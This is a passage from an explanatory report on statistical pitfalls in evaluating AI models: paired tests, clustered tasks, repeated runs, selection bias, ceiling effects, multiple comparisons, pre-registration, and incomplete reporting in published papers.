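The unpaired analysis gives a standard error of 4.3 points, or an interval of ±8.4 points. This interval is wider than the paired one because it allows for one condition getting easier tasks by chance, which cannot happen when both conditions use the same tasks. The drop here is significant in both analyses. If the split had been 27 to 13, the drop would have been 7 points, which is significant only in the paired analysis.

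McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10, in either direction, would be by chance. Like Liu and Han's calculation with six tasks, the test counts only the tasks whose outcomes differ, here 40, and treats each as the toss of a fair coin. The probability is about 0.2%. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses the test to compare two models word by word.

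That makes chance a poor explanation for the drop, but it doesn't show which tasks failed because of the instruction. In Liu and Han's experiments, rerunning a hard task set changed a median of 13% of outcomes. At that rate, about 26 of the 200 outcomes would have changed without any new instruction. The evaluator can estimate the net loss from one run of each condition, but needs repeated runs to identify the tasks that account for it.

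### Tasks that belong together

Both calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but coding tasks often are not, because many come from the same project. If one project supplies ten tasks and its full test suite takes 20 minutes, the instruction may cause the model to fail all ten for the same reason, which is closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. Suppose the 200 tasks come from 20 projects, with ten tasks each. The evaluator's software draws 20 projects at random, allowing repeats, takes every task from each, and recalculates the drop. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that does this. Resampling individual tasks would break up the groups and make the result look more precise than it is.

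For groups of equal size, a simple formula shows how much this can matter:

variance multiplier = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of tasks in a group and ρ is the correlation between the effects on two tasks from the same group. With ten tasks per project and a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large and the interval grows from ±6 to about ±10.1, so the 10-point drop is just short of significant. The correction can be larger in real evaluations. Miller found that grouping roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, but raised it by only about 10% on another reading test.

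Repeated attempts at one task also form a group. If an evaluator runs 200 tasks five times each, they should average the five results for each task before calculating anything else, because the 1,000 results are not independent.

### More tasks or more runs

A score can vary by chance because the benchmark might have included easier or harder tasks, or because the model might have done better or worse on the same tasks. Extra runs reduce only the second kind of variation. In an example where task difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that two runs per task cut the variance of a score by a third, four runs cut it by half, and no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds.

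Repetition helps more when the evaluator pairs the tasks, because pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty and leaves mainly the variation between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimates how large a difference has to be to count as significant on HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks:

| Analysis | Difference needed (points) |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 12 |
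| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 |

Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published pass rates. When two models are each run once, the standard error of their paired difference is usually close to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is one model's pass rate and n is the number of tasks. For the company's experiment, this gives 2.8 points, slightly below the true 3.1. For two models that each pass about 80% of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, it gives 1.8 points, so a lead of less than about 3.5 points could easily be due to chance.

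### The selection trap

To rule out lack of skill, an evaluator may keep only the tasks that a model has already solved once, then test the model on them again with an obstacle added. But solving a task once takes some luck as well as skill, and the luck does not carry over to the next run. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each task, it will score 100% on the selected tasks in the run used to select them and average about 50% on them in the next, even if no obstacle is added.

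In a more realistic set of 200 tasks, a model might always solve 100 and solve each of the others half the time. It passes about 150 in its first run, and the evaluator keeps only those. An identical second run would pass about 125 of the 150, or 83%. If the evaluator adds an instruction and the model now passes 120, its score on these tasks drops from 100% to 80%, but about 17 of those 20 points come from keeping only the tasks it passed the first time.

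Evaluators can correct this by running a fresh baseline on the tasks they kept. They then compare 120 with about 125, and use the original successes only to choose the tasks. Requiring more successes before keeping a task helps less than one might expect. If the model's success rates across tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the tasks it solves k times out of k have an average success rate of (k + 1)/(k + 2), which is 67% after one success, 80% after three and 91% after nine.

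Capability controls can mislead evaluators in the same way. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each task, whether it gets a bare prompt or a long file of rules, it will pass with the bare prompt and fail with the file on about a quarter of the tasks. An evaluator might count these as failures of instruction handling, even though the file has no effect. Comparing the two pass rates avoids this mistake, because both are 50%.

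When an evaluator repairs a sample of spurious failures and reruns them, some would have passed without the repair. Rerunning a similar sample of failures without repairing them would show how many.

### Scores with no room to move

A factor can look unimportant because the scores are already close to 100%. Suppose better memory halves a model's failures. A model that starts at 60% gains 20 points and reaches 80%, while one that starts at 97% gains only 1.5 points and reaches 98.5%. An evaluator who looked only at points might conclude that memory matters much less to the stronger model. GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores in the provider's harness have this problem.

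Comparing failure rates as well as points makes the pattern easier to see, but near the top of the scale there may be too few failures to compare. Using harder tasks is a better solution. If a model fails every task in a benchmark, the benchmark cannot show that an obstacle lowers the model's performance. Tasks of medium difficulty are the most informative, but an evaluator who picks them by their results must again run a new baseline.

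### The best of twenty prompts

Trying many prompts and reporting the best one inflates a score even if all the prompts are equally good. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks under any of 20 prompts, the scores will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest will typically be about 59%. Compared with an equally good baseline prompt that the evaluator ran only once, the highest-scoring prompt would typically seem to add about 9 points.

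Looking for the best prompt is reasonable when the aim is to measure capability, as long as the evaluator chooses the prompt on one set of tasks and scores it on another. In this example, the winning prompt would fall back to about 50% on the held-out tasks, whereas a prompt that really helped would keep most of its lead.

The same thing happens when an evaluator tests many factors and reports the significant ones. With 20 independent tests of factors that have no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will be significant at the usual 5% threshold. Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. The p-value of 0.002 from the company's experiment would still be significant if it were the smallest of 20, but not if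 it were the smallest of 36.

Chandrahas applied this correction to published scores for nine models, which make 36 possible pairs, on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The three smallest of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant. The developers had published only total scores, so Chandrahas could not compare the models' answers question by question. Such a paired analysis might have found some of those three gaps significant.

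### Planning the analysis in advance

Most of these biases come from decisions that evaluators make after seeing some results, so several proposals would have them decide earlier. In its protocol for elicitation experiments, AISI's Science of Evaluations team asks researchers to choose a suitable baseline, state the type of analysis and run a small pilot study. The team also asks them to keep test material from leaking into their tuning data, and to consider whether the test tasks differ from the ones they tuned on.

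Other items in AISI's checklist concern the elicitation itself. Researchers should fix glaring failures, make sure the model has appropriate tools and try all the prompting techniques that might help. They must also report negative results, mainly so that colleagues do not repeat the work. If they report the best of 20 prompts, a reader who knows about the other 19 can discount the result accordingly. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as norms that are still developing.

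In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues borrow a stronger safeguard, pre-registration, from medicine and psychology. Researchers who pre-register a study file their methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped repository before they collect data. PREP-Eval divides an evaluation into six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The evaluator registers the plan, publicly or privately, at the end of the third phase and explains any departures from it in the final report.

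Elicitation is hard to register fully in advance because evaluators can't specify a prompt they haven't discovered yet. PREP-Eval partly allows for this, since it includes pilot tests and lets evaluators revise the plan if they document the changes. Evaluators could also register the parts that don't depend on the prompt, such as how to split the tasks, how long to keep tuning, how to count refusals and cheating, and which final comparison to make. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, so that rule is worth settling before the results come in.

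Pre-registration doesn't fix a bad design, since an evaluator can register a comparison that changes three things at once. Carro and colleagues also have little evidence yet about how well their protocol works in AI. They illustrate it with six cases, but five apply it retrospectively to other people's studies, and the sixth is hypothetical. They rely mostly on experience in other sciences, where registration tends to reduce false positives.

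### What published papers leave out

Readers need to know how researchers tested a model to judge whether a result supports a claim about capability. *Frontier Lag*, an audit of papers on language models, measures how often they provide this information. The auditors searched an academic database for papers published from January 2022 to early April 2026. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 tested a named model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law or coding. The auditors obtained a readable full text for 4,766 of those. The table shows how often these full texts reported each detail, counting only papers to which that detail applied.

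| Detail | Papers that report it (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | 71.9 |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2 |
| Date of the evaluation | 18.4 |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6 |
| Every setting that applied | 1.2 |

Coding papers were slightly better than average on the last measure, at 2.4%, but only 5% of them gave a date, compared with 28% of medical papers. Complete reporting rose from 0.6% of papers in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. Abstracts contain even less detail, with 2.2% of those on reasoning models mentioning whether reasoning was on. This is less serious, since an abstract has little room for settings. It is more worrying that about 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

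*Frontier Lag* also estimates how far the tested models trailed the best ones available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But the estimate depends on how the auditors filled in details that the papers left out. When a paper gave no test date, the auditors assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Many papers wrote "ChatGPT" without a version, which the main analysis counts as GPT-3.5.

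A language model extracted all this information, and two people coded a sample of papers to check some of its judgements. The audit doesn't show that any particular paper reached a wrong conclusion. If a paper doesn't mention tools, they may have been useless for the task it tested, or the model may have failed because it lacked them, and a reader can't tell which.

The audit proposes VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist that includes the exact model version, test date, reasoning mode, tools, harness and prompt. NAAIMES would add the company that served the model, whether safeguards were on, and the settings that the evaluators tried and discarded. It also helps to report results under more than one condition, as ARC Prize now does for its two harnesses. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, sets the broader aim of letting others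 interpret an evaluation and, where feasible, replicate it.

Fully disclosing how evaluators brought out a dangerous capability could help someone else do the same. AISI lists what to share as an open question. The problem is much smaller for ordinary coding benchmarks. A table of which tasks passed under each condition doesn't reveal solutions, and it would let any reader run the paired tests that Chandrahas could not.
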